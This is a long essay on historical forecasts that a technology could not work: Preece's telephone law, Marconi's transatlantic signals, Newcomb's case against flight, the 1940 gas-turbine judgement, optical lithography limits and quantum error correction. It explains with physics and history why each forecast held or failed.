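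The London to Paris telephone line was a good test of Preece's law. Preece multiplied the line's resistance of 693 ohms by its capacity of 10.62 microfarads to get a KR of 7,359, which he took to mean that speech should be very good. It was better than he predicted, and people could talk through Paris to Brussels and, with difficulty, to Marseilles, more than 900 miles away. Preece reported that the line was "much better than it ought to have been". But he kept the law and subtracted a quantity M from the capacity, which he attributed to a helpful interaction between the opposite currents in the two wires. His explanation therefore relied on a magnetic effect, even though he had just set the inductance to zero.

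Preece also objected to the mathematics in general. He said theorists analysed telephone currents as sine waves, whereas the currents from a microphone were irregular pulses that did not follow that law. He was right about the shape of the currents, but any such current is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Because Heaviside's equations are linear, an engineer can work out what happens to each wave and add up the results. Preece continued to recommend twisted pairs with low resistance and low capacity for the future.

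He was also powerful enough to obstruct Heaviside. Grace's Guide records that he took steps to block Heaviside's publication, and that Heaviside afterwards denounced him at every opportunity. Heaviside had suggested putting coils into the line, with plenty of copper to keep their resistance down and plenty of iron to raise their inductance. But his case had a real gap, because he conceded that nobody yet had direct evidence that this would help.

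Two Americans developed loading coils at the end of the century. According to the Royal Society obituary *Oliver Heaviside*, Michael Pupin developed his about ten years after Heaviside's work, and Heaviside had also invented the method. George Campbell, an engineer with the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, arrived at loading independently. Sharpgiving's *Oliver Heaviside* describes Campbell's plan to put a coil at every manhole along a 46-mile cable for Pittsburgh.

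The spacing of the coils was critical. Heaviside's equations assume that inductance is spread evenly along the line. Separate coils imitate this only below a cut-off frequency of 1/(π√(LC)), where L is now the inductance of one coil and C the capacity of the cable between one coil and the next. Above the cut-off, the line blocks the signal. In our example, with coils every mile, the cut-off is about 3,600 cycles a second. With coils of twice the inductance every two miles, the average inductance is the same but the cut-off falls to about 1,800. Campbell's paper on loaded lines reported that unimpaired speech needs frequencies well above 2,000, so the second cable would muffle speech. An engineer who tried a few large coils far apart could easily have concluded that Preece was right.

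### Marconi and the curve of the Earth

Radio waves, like light, are electromagnetic waves, and light travels in straight lines. From the top of a 50-metre mast, the sea horizon is about 25 kilometres away. People therefore generally believed that the Earth's curvature made a transatlantic signal impossible (Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, *Atlantic crossing*). Ratcliffe (1974), in *Scientists' reactions to Marconi's transatlantic radio experiment*, describes the obstacle as a wall of ocean 160 kilometres high. The figure depends on how one measures it. If the stations are 3,500 kilometres apart, a straight line between them passes about 240 kilometres below the surface at its midpoint.

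Guglielmo Marconi thought that radio waves would follow the curve of the Earth. He had some evidence, because in January 1901 he had sent signals 186 miles from the Isle of Wight to the Lizard in Cornwall, well past the horizon. Bussey (1999), in *Marconi's Atlantic Leap*, reports that Marconi's company put £50,000, equal to several million today, into the attempt to send a signal across the Atlantic.

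Marconi built a transmitter more powerful than any before it at Poldhu in Cornwall and took a receiver to Newfoundland. Balloons failed to hold up the aerial and the wind carried off a kite, so he hung the aerial from another kite. At agreed times his staff in Cornwall sent the letter S, three dots in Morse code. On 12 December 1901 Marconi and his assistant George Kemp listened through a telephone earpiece and reported hearing it. *The Progress of Electric Space Telegraphy* (Marconi, 1902) is his own account, which he gave to the Royal Institution in London six months later.

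Some people doubted Marconi at the time, and some still do. Only he and Kemp heard the signal, both knew what to listen for, and they made no recording. Three faint clicks are also easy to imagine in atmospheric noise. The most serious objection is that, by day, the lower part of the upper atmosphere absorbs waves of the frequency Poldhu was probably using. Belrose, a radio engineer who studied the experiment, estimates that frequency at about 850 kilohertz, and it was daytime on both sides of the Atlantic when the two men listened. The *Marconi Beacon Experiment*, an article in a radio history journal, quotes the judgement that the times and frequencies were the worst possible for the route.

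Spark transmitters also produce frequencies much higher than their main one, and these can cross an ocean by day. Marconi's receiver was untuned, so it could have picked them up. Some analysts think only these harmonics could have got through in 1901, but nobody can now establish whether Poldhu transmitted enough power at those frequencies.

Better evidence came two months later, when Marconi sailed west on the liner *Philadelphia* with a tuned receiver that printed signals on paper tape. He recorded letters from Poldhu about 2,100 miles away by night, but lost the signal at about 700 miles by day. The trip showed that radio waves could travel far around the Earth, so the forecast that the Earth's curve would stop them had failed by February 1902, whatever he had heard in December. The trip also makes his December claim harder to believe, because he had listened by day in Newfoundland, about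 2,100 miles from Poldhu.

Explaining the result took longer. Waves bend a little around obstacles, which is called diffraction, and long waves bend more than short ones. Several mathematicians tried to show that diffraction could carry Marconi's waves across the Atlantic. Ratcliffe writes that other scientists exposed the errors in these attempts with simple physical arguments, and EBSCO's *Kennelly and Heaviside Theorize Existence of the Ionosphere* confirms that the calculated effect was too small. The doubters had been right that a wave travelling along the surface would not reach across the Atlantic, because such waves follow the Earth's curve for only a short way past the horizon, as Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador explains.

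In 1902 Arthur Kennelly in the United States and Heaviside in England independently proposed that a layer high in the atmosphere conducts electricity and reflects radio waves back down. A wave can cross an ocean by bouncing between this layer and the sea. According to Ratcliffe, Kennelly and Heaviside assumed that the upper air conducts well simply because its pressure is low. Low pressure isn't enough, and the upper air conducts mainly because radiation from the Sun knocks electrons out of its atoms. Physicists first confirmed the layer, now called the ionosphere, by direct measurement in the mid-1920s.

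### Who could have known?

None of the three solutions removed the obstacle. Henry's wire had as much resistance as before, loading coils left KR (the product of a line's capacitance and resistance) unchanged or raised it slightly, and the Earth remained opaque to radio waves. The cases differ in how much an informed person could have worked out in advance.

Anyone who knew Ohm's law could have answered Barlow with a few lines of arithmetic. Ohm's work had attracted almost no attention and did not appear in English until 1841, so Henry worked without it. He varied the battery as well as the wire. When an expert has measured how performance falls as one quantity grows, it helps to ask which other quantities were held fixed and whether there was a reason to fix them at those values.

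Preece's mistake is harder to excuse because he had more information. When he reported on the London to Paris line, the fuller theory was already in print and the line had performed better than his law allowed. His case suggests looking at how an expert handles a result that beats a predicted limit. If the result is unexplained, it is evidence that the theory behind the limit has left something out, and a correction made to save the theory can hide the omission.

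Radio offered no such opening. A careful physicist in 1900 would have known of only two ways for a wave to get from Cornwall to Newfoundland, the straight path and diffraction, and would have been right to reject both. That left only the possibility of an unknown route. The one hint of such a route came in 1882, before radio existed, when the physicist Balfour Stewart suggested that electric currents flow in the upper atmosphere to explain small daily changes in the Earth's magnetism.

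Marconi's success is weak evidence that he understood the problem better than his critics. He had seen signals pass the horizon, which was a good reason to try a longer distance, but he had no sound theory of why they would cross an ocean. If the Earth had no ionosphere, he would have had much the same grounds for confidence, but the signals would not have arrived.

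## How flight was judged impossible, and what the argument left out

Marconi's signals crossed the Atlantic because of a layer in the atmosphere that nobody had yet discovered. The first aeroplane needed no such discovery, although the astronomer Simon Newcomb had argued that it would. Newcomb, Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve, based his case on a correct geometrical law relating size to weight. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences also started from sound figures when it judged gas turbines too heavy for aircraft, although a jet had flown in Germany the year before.

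### Newcomb's argument from size

Newcomb set out the law in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article for McClure's Magazine in September 1901. He imagined two flying machines, identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of its wing must carry twice as much. A bigger engine would not make up the difference, because Newcomb expected it to give more than four times the power but less than eight. Thinner parts would save weight but would be too weak.

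Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. A watchmaker would build it, and it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Animals seemed to confirm this. The most numerous fliers are insects, and the largest, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal. Newcomb wrote that a machine able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force". A sheet of this metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick should weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. The metal should also be strong enough to make a powerful, light engine.

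The geologist Joseph LeConte had published a similar argument in Popular Science Monthly in 1888. He reasoned that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, although nature has had ages to produce a heavier one. He also held that an animal's body is a better machine than anything an engineer can hope to build, so no flying machine could exceed that limit either. But a machine with an engine, fuel and a driver would have to weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. The step from animals to machines is weak, because the size of the largest bird shows at most what muscle can lift. LeConte's limit was too low even for animals, since many palaeontologists now put the largest pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, at around 200 kilograms (440 pounds).

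The demand for a new material was older still. In 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* carried the claim that man would not fly until someone found a material that combined the greatest strength with the least weight. The writer meant a machine powered by the flier's own muscles.

Newcomb returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a full-sized machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed at its launch. He repeated the argument from size and added an objection about landing, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. He wrote that only speed holds an aeroplane up, and he imagined a speed of several hundred feet per second. When the pilot slows down, the machine begins to fall. He can tilt the wing more steeply, but that increases the resistance, and once he stops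 he "falls a dead mass". Newcomb had also argued in 1901 that a steamship whose engine breaks down floats until help comes, whereas a flying machine would drop.

He also answered readers who argued that nothing was impossible because people had already seen many wonders. He replied that this inference was not sound for "a wonder long sought and never found". Nobody a century earlier had dreamed of the telegraph or the telephone, he argued, but people had always wanted to fly. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

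Newcomb had a point, because a long, unsuccessful search is a reason to lower the catch-all probability for unlisted routes. But the earlier failures were weak evidence about what an inventor could do in 1901, since for nearly all of those thousands of years nobody had a light engine and very few people had practised controlling a machine in the air. His comparison with squaring the circle is weaker, because the mathematicians had a proof that covered every construction with ruler and compass, whereas his law covered only enlarged copies of one design.

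In 1906 Newcomb combined the two articles in a chapter of a book, now online as Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. The chapter contains his most quoted sentence, in which he considered it as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be that "no possible combination" of the materials, machines and forces then known would let men fly long distances. He had been more cautious in 1903. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reproduces a passage from the Independent in which he says his conclusion does not necessarily follow from past experience. He also thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents. The book omits the first remark and changes "quite likely" to "not impossible". By 1906 the Wright brothers had flown 24 miles in a single flight, though few people had seen it.

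### Testing the argument with the lift equation

The upward force on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC_L,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight W, so the machine needs a speed of

v = √(2W/ρSC_L).

Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight W by 8 and the wing area S by 4, so v² must double and the speed v must rise by a factor of 1.41. The power required is the drag times the speed. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, drag also rises by a factor of 8, so the power required rises by a factor of 8 × 1.41, or 11.3. Newcomb expected the larger engine to give less than 8 times the power, so the difficulty he described was somewhat worse than he stated.

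But this calculation only compares a machine with its own enlarged copy. The size at which flight becomes impossible also depends on how much spare power the smaller machine had. If engine power rose in proportion to weight, a model with twice the power it needed could be made four times as long, and 64 times as heavy, before the surplus ran out. If power rose only with the square of the length, the surplus would run out at four times the original weight. Newcomb placed real engines somewhere between these cases. He did not calculate the limit, which would have required figures for engine weight and flying speed.

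Some figures from tests of powered machines existed. Chanute (1904), a retired American engineer who built gliders and advised the Wrights, surveyed the state of the art in Popular Science Monthly a few months after their first flight. Langley's steam-driven models each flew about three-quarters of a mile in 1896 and weighed about 25 to 30 pounds, far more than a watchmaker's toy. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim tested a steam-driven machine that weighed 8,000 pounds and had about 4,000 square feet of wing. It ran along a track under a guard rail meant to hold it down. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its whole weight, and on the last run the machine tore up part of the guard rail.

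The lift equation fits both Maxim's machine and the Wrights'. Their 1903 Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing, so each square foot carried 1.5 pounds, compared with 2 pounds on Maxim's machine. At the same lift coefficient, Maxim should have needed 1.17 times the Wrights' speed. Orville Wright's telegram home, quoted at the start of *The Achievement of Flight*, a history of aerodynamics, gives their average speed through the air as 31 miles an hour, which puts Maxim's required speed at about 36. A copy of the Flyer enlarged to 4,000 square feet of wing would have weighed about 16,500 pounds, twice as much as Maxim's machine. The law for enlarged copies did not apply to his machine because it had a different design.

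Newcomb knew about Maxim's test, but he took Maxim's failure to follow it up as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out a way round Newcomb's law, which was to add more small wings instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed that his law covered only machines built on the same model. He asked how anyone would combine the force of so many small machines, but did not pursue the question.

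His objection about landing depends on the machine's speed. He illustrated the principle with a flat plane only ten feet square, and a small surface at a slight angle does need to move fast. The Flyer had five times that area, with curved wings that met the air at a steeper angle, and it flew at 45 feet per second through the air. At 300 feet per second, it would have had about 44 times as much energy to lose in landing. It also flew into a wind of 21 miles an hour on 17 December 1903, so it crossed the sand at only about 10 miles an hour.

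To land, a pilot comes close to the ground and then tilts the wing upwards, which raises C_L and lets the wing support the weight at a lower speed. The extra resistance that worried Newcomb helps here by slowing the machine. If the engine fails higher up, the aeroplane glides, and gravity supplies the power. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, it travels seven feet forward for every foot it drops. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal reportedly made more than 2,000 flights from hillsides without an engine before 1901, so Newcomb could have known that gliding was possible. Gliding was dangerous, and Lilienthal died when a gust upset his machine, but Newcomb was wrong to call an engine failure "necessarily fatal".

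### What the Wrights supplied

Chanute thought that Maxim, Langley and the French inventor Clément Ader, who built a steam-driven machine in 1897, had all failed because their machines were unstable. With better balance and strength, he thought, the machines might have flown. He had considered stability the main problem for a decade, writing in his August 1893 article *Aeroplanes* that keeping a machine in equilibrium was the hardest task in flight and perhaps the most important. Newcomb hardly discussed stability in his argument against flight.

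Lilienthal kept his balance by swinging his body, which moved the centre of gravity back under the lift. This gets harder as machines grow, because the pilot becomes a smaller share of the weight. Chanute tried moving the wings instead. The Wrights went further and gave the pilot control over all three of the ways an aircraft can turn:

- **Roll.** Cables twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose.
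- **Pitch.** A small horizontal surface in front of the wings tipped the nose up or down.
- **Yaw.** A vertical rudder at the back turned the nose left or right. It was needed because the wing with more lift also has more drag, which swings the nose the wrong way in a turn. On the 1903 Flyer the Wrights linked the rudder to the wing-twisting cables, so that the two moved together, and they gave it a separate control only in 1905.

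The Wrights practised with gliders for three years before adding an engine. Chanute reports thousands of glides without an accident, some of them hovering in the wind for more than a minute.

The Wrights also replaced unreliable data. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, so they built a small wind tunnel that autumn and tested up to 200 wing shapes. The constant that engineers used to convert speed into air pressure was about 50% too high. In the tunnel, long, narrow wings gave more lift for their drag than short, wide ones. The Wrights treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle and designed theirs from the same measurements. Tests on replicas suggest that they turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into useful thrust.

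They could not find a suitable engine for sale, so they built one that ran on petrol. It gave 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. Chanute's survey, which also covers airships, shows how quickly engines had been getting lighter:

| Year | Builder | Type | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Giffard (airship) | Steam | 3 | 154 |
| 1884 | Tissandier (airship) | Electric | 1.5 | 411 |
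| 1885 | Renard and Krebs (airship) | Electric | 9 | 130 |
| 1897 | Ader (aeroplane) | Steam | 40 | 7 |
| 1903 | Wright brothers (aeroplane) | Petrol | 12 | 15 |

Newcomb considered only machines driven by "electricity or steam", but a good steam engine might have been enough for flight. A petrol engine certainly made things easier, and people often say that Newcomb's mistake was not to foresee it. Yet Ader's steam engine was lighter for its power than the Wrights' petrol engine, even allowing several pounds per horsepower for water. The Wrights stood out for how little power they needed. The Flyer carried about 62 pounds for each horsepower, whereas Ader's machine was supposed to lift 27 and Maxim's lifted 22. The Flyer was slow, its propellers were good, and the pilot lay flat, which by Chanute's estimate cut the resistance of his body by four-fifths.

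The Wrights' control system was an engineering substitute. Newcomb had argued that a flying machine could not have anything like a bird's muscles, which respond instantly to its brain. The Wrights instead gave a human pilot a few cables to pull. The braced biplane was also a substitute. A sheet of aluminium with Newcomb's dimensions weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so a metal of nearly the right weight already existed, but the sheet would have been floppy. The Wrights stretched cloth over two light wooden wings and tied them together with struts and wires, so the structure's shape made it stiff. The petrol engine was a substitute for the boiler, though other people had developed it for other purposes. The wind-tunnel data and the propellers were ordinary improvements, since they made known parts work better.

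None of this involved a new metal or force. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) made the same point when Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. Newcomb had limited his claim to known materials, machines and forces. Unlike Comte's forecast, which failed because of something nobody understood when he wrote, Newcomb's failed because of a combination of things people already had.

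The people closest to success had doubts too. Speaking in Paris in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. He was recalling a private conversation seven years later, as a joke against himself at a dinner in his honour, so the story doesn't establish what he believed in 1901. If he did say it, it was probably that summer, when their glider was performing far worse than they had calculated. In any case, the brothers kept working and looked for the error.

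### The gas turbine that was too heavy to fly

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns, and the hot gas drives a turbine. The turbine has to drive the compressor, and only the power left over is useful. Suppose the turbine produces 300 horsepower and the compressor takes 200, which leaves 100. If engineers make each 10% more efficient, the turbine produces 330 and the compressor takes 182. The useful power rises to 148 with no extra weight. Small improvements in the parts can therefore greatly reduce the engine's weight per horsepower.

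*The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950) explains how the National Academy of Sciences came to study the gas turbine. In 1938 an American naval officer sent home an enthusiastic report on the turbines that Swiss firms were building for locomotives and power stations. The Navy asked the Academy whether gas turbines could also drive ships. After almost two years, a committee gave an optimistic answer and recommended a naval programme, including a test turbine that could run continuously at 1,500°F. The Navy placed its first contract in December 1940.

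The committee's June 1940 report also commented on aircraft. Aircraft piston engines weighed about 1.1 pounds per horsepower. As historians usually quote the passage, the committee put the minimum for a gas turbine at about 13 to 15 pounds, even with higher temperatures, and thought existing materials could not bring that figure close to the piston engine's.

The estimate matches the industrial machines of the time. *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* (McCutcheon, 2023) gives their weight as about 13 pounds per horsepower and says that knowing about them put US Army planners off the idea of gas turbines for aircraft. The leading manufacturer was the Swiss firm Brown-Boveri. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a gas turbine advocate who recalled that the firm's chief engineer, Adolph Meyer, did not believe anyone could make a gas turbine light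 enough to fly.

Hans von Ohain had run a demonstration jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle tested his in England a month later. On 27 August 1939, a Heinkel aircraft flew on one of von Ohain's engines. Both countries kept the work secret, so the committee had no reason to know that someone had already refuted its conclusion, but it could have asked why industrial turbines were so heavy.

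The engines were heavy largely because their owners wanted low running costs and long life. A power station or a ship runs its engines for many thousands of hours, so fuel matters more than weight. To save fuel, designers added regenerators, large heat exchangers that use the exhaust to warm the air before it reaches the flame, and intercoolers, which cool the air partway through compression. Simpson and Sawyer write that in 1950 a marine gas turbine with these additions, built to be as economical as steam, still weighed nearly as much as steam machinery, which they put at 16 pounds per horsepower. The committee's estimate was therefore still about right ten years later for the kind of engine it had studied.

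Aircraft designers needed a different kind of turbine. The aircraft engines that Simpson and Sawyer describe had no regenerator, were built to last only about 500 hours, and weighed 2 pounds per horsepower or less. They burned more fuel, but an aircraft could accept this because the engine was so much lighter. Suppose that a heavy turbine weighs 13 pounds per horsepower and burns half a pound of fuel per horsepower each hour, while a light one weighs 2 pounds and burns one pound. The light engine and its fuel together weigh less on any trip shorter than 22 hours. Nearly every flight is shorter than that, but a ship may be at sea for weeks.

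Whittle and von Ohain also eliminated the propeller. In a jet engine, the turbine only has to drive the compressor, and the exhaust pushes the aircraft along. A jet's weight per horsepower depends on how fast it flies, because its power is its thrust multiplied by its speed. At 375 miles an hour, one pound of thrust equals one horsepower. An engine that weighs one pound per pound of thrust therefore weighs one pound per horsepower at that speed, matching a piston engine, but 3.75 pounds per horsepower at 100 miles an hour. As with Newcomb, the verdict depended on a speed that was left out of the argument. High speed also favored the jet because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound.

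The new layout was simple but hard to build. Whittle (1945) describes the engine he ordered in 1936 as having a single-stage compressor, a single-stage turbine on the same shaft and one combustion chamber. He wanted the compressor to raise air pressure about fourfold, and he writes that every major part went beyond all previous engineering experience. Better alloys helped later, but the saving in weight did not come from exceptionally hot gas. British jet engines at the end of the war ran their turbines at about 750°C (1,380°F), cooler than the committee's proposed test turbine.

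Some Americans had seen the opportunity. Vladimir Pavlecka, an engineer at Northrop Aircraft, began designing a gas turbine for aircraft in January 1940. In August, two months after the Academy's report, the company offered the Navy a 2,000-horsepower engine weighing about 2,500 pounds without its propeller gearing, or 1.25 pounds per horsepower. It guaranteed only a normal output of 1,500 horsepower from an engine under 3,000 pounds. Officials had good reason to question these figures. The design assumed very efficient parts that nobody had tested together, and the company spent ten years developing it. But the proposal shows that an engineer who started from what an aircraft needed could arrive, on paper, at a weight per horsepower one-tenth of the committee's figure.

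The industrial approach hampered an earlier American attempt to build a gas turbine for aircraft. Robert Lasley, a former steam turbine engineer, had a gas turbine running by July 1934. According to McCutcheon, he tried to match the fuel economy of piston engines, so his designs became complicated and resembled factory machinery. No branch of the armed forces supported him.

The country's aeronautical research agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, also missed the jet engine. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames its committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology. That strategy is usually good, and it had made piston engines very light, which raised the standard any new engine had to meet.

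The Academy's committee had a better starting point than the power station in the turbosupercharger, which American engineers had been developing for aircraft since the First World War. The engine's exhaust gas drives a small turbine, which powers a compressor that feeds the engine more air at high altitude. The compressor uses all the turbine's power, so the device did not prove that a gas turbine could propel an aircraft. But aircraft were already flying with turbosuperchargers, which showed that a hot turbine and a compressor on one shaft could be light enough to fly.

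## Computing hardware: predicted limits that moved and limits that held

The Academy's committee mistook the weight of one kind of gas turbine for a property of all of them. Chip engineers have made a similar mistake several times with optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. Since 1977 they have used a correct formula to predict the smallest features that light can print, but chipmakers have kept printing smaller ones. Theorists answered an objection to quantum computers within a few years, though the first convincing experiments took almost three decades. Processor clock speeds, by contrast, stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and nobody has found a way to restart their growth.

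### How small can light print?

To print a layer of a chip, a machine projects the pattern on a mask (a kind of stencil) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called a resist. The smallest half-pitch it can print, meaning half the repeat distance in a set of evenly spaced lines, is

R = k₁λ/NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, equals n sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer (1 for air) and θ is the largest angle from the lens's axis at which light reaches the wafer. The factor k₁ covers nearly everything else, including the mask, the resist, the illumination angle and how well the factory controls the process.

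In a single exposure, k₁ can't go below 0.25. Closely spaced lines on the mask split the light into separate beams, and the lens must collect at least two of them to form an image. For lines with a repeat distance P, the sines of the angles of neighbouring beams differ by λ/P. The lens accepts beams whose sines span at most 2NA, so P must be at least λ/(2NA) and the half-pitch at least λ/(4NA).

| Period | Wavelength | NA | k₁ | Half-pitch |
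|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 436 nm | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1.25 µm (1,250 nm) |
| About 2010 | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.3 | 43 nm |
| About 2020 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.3 | 12 nm |

The half-pitch shrinks by a factor of 29 from the first row to the second. The shorter wavelength contributes a factor of 2.3, the larger aperture 4.8 and the lower k₁ 2.7. Most of the gain therefore came from the aperture and k₁, which experts in the late 1970s had treated as nearly fixed.

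### Henderson's study of the 1977 limit

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Rebecca Henderson (1994) investigated how the experts had arrived at their predicted limits. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry between March 1987 and May 1988. She also collected the costs and sales of every project to develop a commercial lithography machine from 1962 to 1986, and sent her draft histories to participants for correction.

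Henderson found that experts in 1977 assumed a k₁ of about 1, a largest practical NA of about 0.167 and a shortest practical wavelength of about 240 nanometres. The formula then gives a limit of 1.44 micrometres. She calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but a mercury lamp's i-line is at 365 nanometres, which would give 2.2 micrometres. The exact forecast is therefore uncertain, though chipmakers later passed both figures easily.

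The limit on NA came from a second formula, for the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer can sit above or below the ideal position and still receive a sharp image:

depth of focus = k₂λ/NA²,

with k₂ about 0.5. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Setting 0.5λ/NA² equal to 3λ/NA gives an NA of 1/6, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so the limit seemed to follow from optics alone. But the factor of three was only the safety margin that factories needed at the time. As they got better at managing focus, they accepted a ratio of one to one, and the same equation then allows an NA of 0.5.

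The experts had also assumed that the machines would keep the same basic design. The leading machines of the late 1970s focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to raise their NA above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which came out in 1978, didn't have this restriction. Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs in lens-making, which experts had considered a mature craft. Meanwhile, better resists and process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

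Henderson concludes that a technology's limits depend on its components, its users and the technologies around it, as well as on its own design and the laws of physics. Engineers had spent years improving one design, so they stopped noticing their assumptions about those other factors and mistook current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, the formula would have seemed in hindsight to be a sufficient explanation.

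Her interviews and project records support this account well for lithography. She also claims that any prediction based on a product's own technological logic is likely to be fundamentally misleading, but a study of one industry can't establish that.

### Later forecasts, and what passed them

Henderson reported that experts now put the limit at about 0.20 micrometres and that, at current rates, another technology would replace optics at the leading edge within three or four years. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore could see no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 micrometres. In Optics & Photonics News in 2010, Mordechai Rothschild of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recalled a 2002 forecast about the 45-nanometre generation of chips and made a forecast of his own.

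| Date of forecast | Predicted limit for optics | What passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | About 1.4 µm | Larger lenses, tighter control of focus, better resists |
| Early 1990s | About 0.20 µm | Light of 248 nm, phase-shift masks, angled illumination |
| 1995 | 0.18 µm with conventional optics | The same |
| 2002 | 45 nm, unless someone made a major invention | Immersion in water, double patterning |
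| 2010 | Risky to expect repeated patterning to work below 23 nm | Quadruple patterning, then extreme ultraviolet light |

A phase-shift mask puts light from neighbouring openings half a wavelength out of step, so the waves cancel where they overlap and leave a sharp dark line. Immersion lithography fills the gap between lens and wafer with water, whose refractive index is 1.44 for light of 193 nanometres. This raised the numerical aperture, which can't exceed 1 in air, to 1.35.

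Double patterning avoids the minimum for k₁, which applies only to a single exposure. A factory can print every second line and then print the rest in between. It can also coat both sides of each line with another material and remove the original, which leaves two lines where there was one. Optics & Photonics News reports an effective k₁ of 0.15 for the second method. Both methods are engineering substitutes because they produce finer patterns without a sharper lens.

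Moore conceded that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but he thought that this time the materials would be the problem, because almost everything absorbs light of very short wavelengths. He was wrong about 0.18 micrometres, but the materials problem was real. From 1997 to 2003 the industry tried to move from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light, then gave up largely because of the materials and the cost of growing crystals for the lenses.

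The 2002 forecaster did better. He said that other technologies would have to take over at 45 nanometres "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". The forecast was not wrong, because it allowed for such inventions and they arrived. He was less successful with the alternatives. His examples were extreme ultraviolet and electron projection, and neither was ready in time.

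Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, entered mass production at the end of the 2010s. Even air absorbs it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors in place of lenses. The light comes from droplets of tin that a laser turns into plasma. Many engineers count EUV machines as optical because they still project a reduced image of a mask. Others would call EUV the successor to optical lithography, arriving about forty years after experts first said one was due.

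### X-rays, the successor that never took over

Many people who believed that optical lithography would soon reach its limit turned to X-rays, whose wavelength of around one nanometre seemed to remove the problem. The first investments in X-ray and electron-beam lithography came before 1970, a trade magazine called X-rays "Optical's Heir" in 1982, and by 1994 IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on them, according to Henderson.

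William Siegle, a veteran of the field, later called X-ray lithography "the big blind alley". In a conference talk reported by SemiWiki, he gave three reasons, the main one being the false assumption that optics would never get below 0.25 micrometres. The X-rays also had to come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Finally, the mask was a thin membrane with a pattern the same size as the finished circuit, so a 50-nanometre error on the mask produced a 50-nanometre error on the chip. Optical masks were typically five times larger than the circuit, which reduced the same error to 10 nanometres.

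X-ray engineers also had to print ever smaller features to replace optics. They designed their first machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres. Robust masks for features that small proved surprisingly hard to make.

IBM may have been right to fund X-ray lithography as insurance in case optical lithography reached its limit. The argument that light was reaching its limit made a successor more valuable, but it was not evidence that X-rays would work. The experts who listed every difficulty with light seem to have underestimated the difficulties with X-rays. EUV lithography, which researchers originally called soft X-ray projection lithography, partly vindicated them, but it succeeded with mirrors that shrink the projected image and without a synchrotron.

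### Quantum computers and the loss of coherence

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. A quantum computer makes these combinations interfere so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor big numbers efficiently, which would break widely used codes. But almost any outside disturbance spoils a qubit's combination, a process physicists call decoherence.

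Errors looked like a fatal problem for quantum computers. If each qubit has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step, a calculation with 100 qubits and 1,000 steps has 100,000 chances to go wrong. We would expect about 100 errors, and the chance of having none is less than one in 10⁴³. In 1995 the physicist William Unruh calculated how severely decoherence would restrict long computations. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, leading experimenters with single atoms and photons, argued in Physics Today that a large quantum computer would be an experimenter's nightmare.

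Ordinary computers protect data by keeping copies. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit, and reading a qubit to check it destroys the combination. Shor published a way round both obstacles in 1995. A simplified version protects the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b set the proportions of 0 and 1, by spreading it over three qubits:

a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

The machine then checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third do. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has flipped. If only the second fails, the third qubit has flipped, and if both fail, the second has. The machine can flip the faulty qubit back without revealing a or b. The checks also handle small errors, because they either restore a slightly disturbed group of qubits or turn the disturbance into a complete flip, which the machine can correct. Qubits can also have errors in the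 sign between the two parts, and Shor's full code used nine qubits to handle both kinds.

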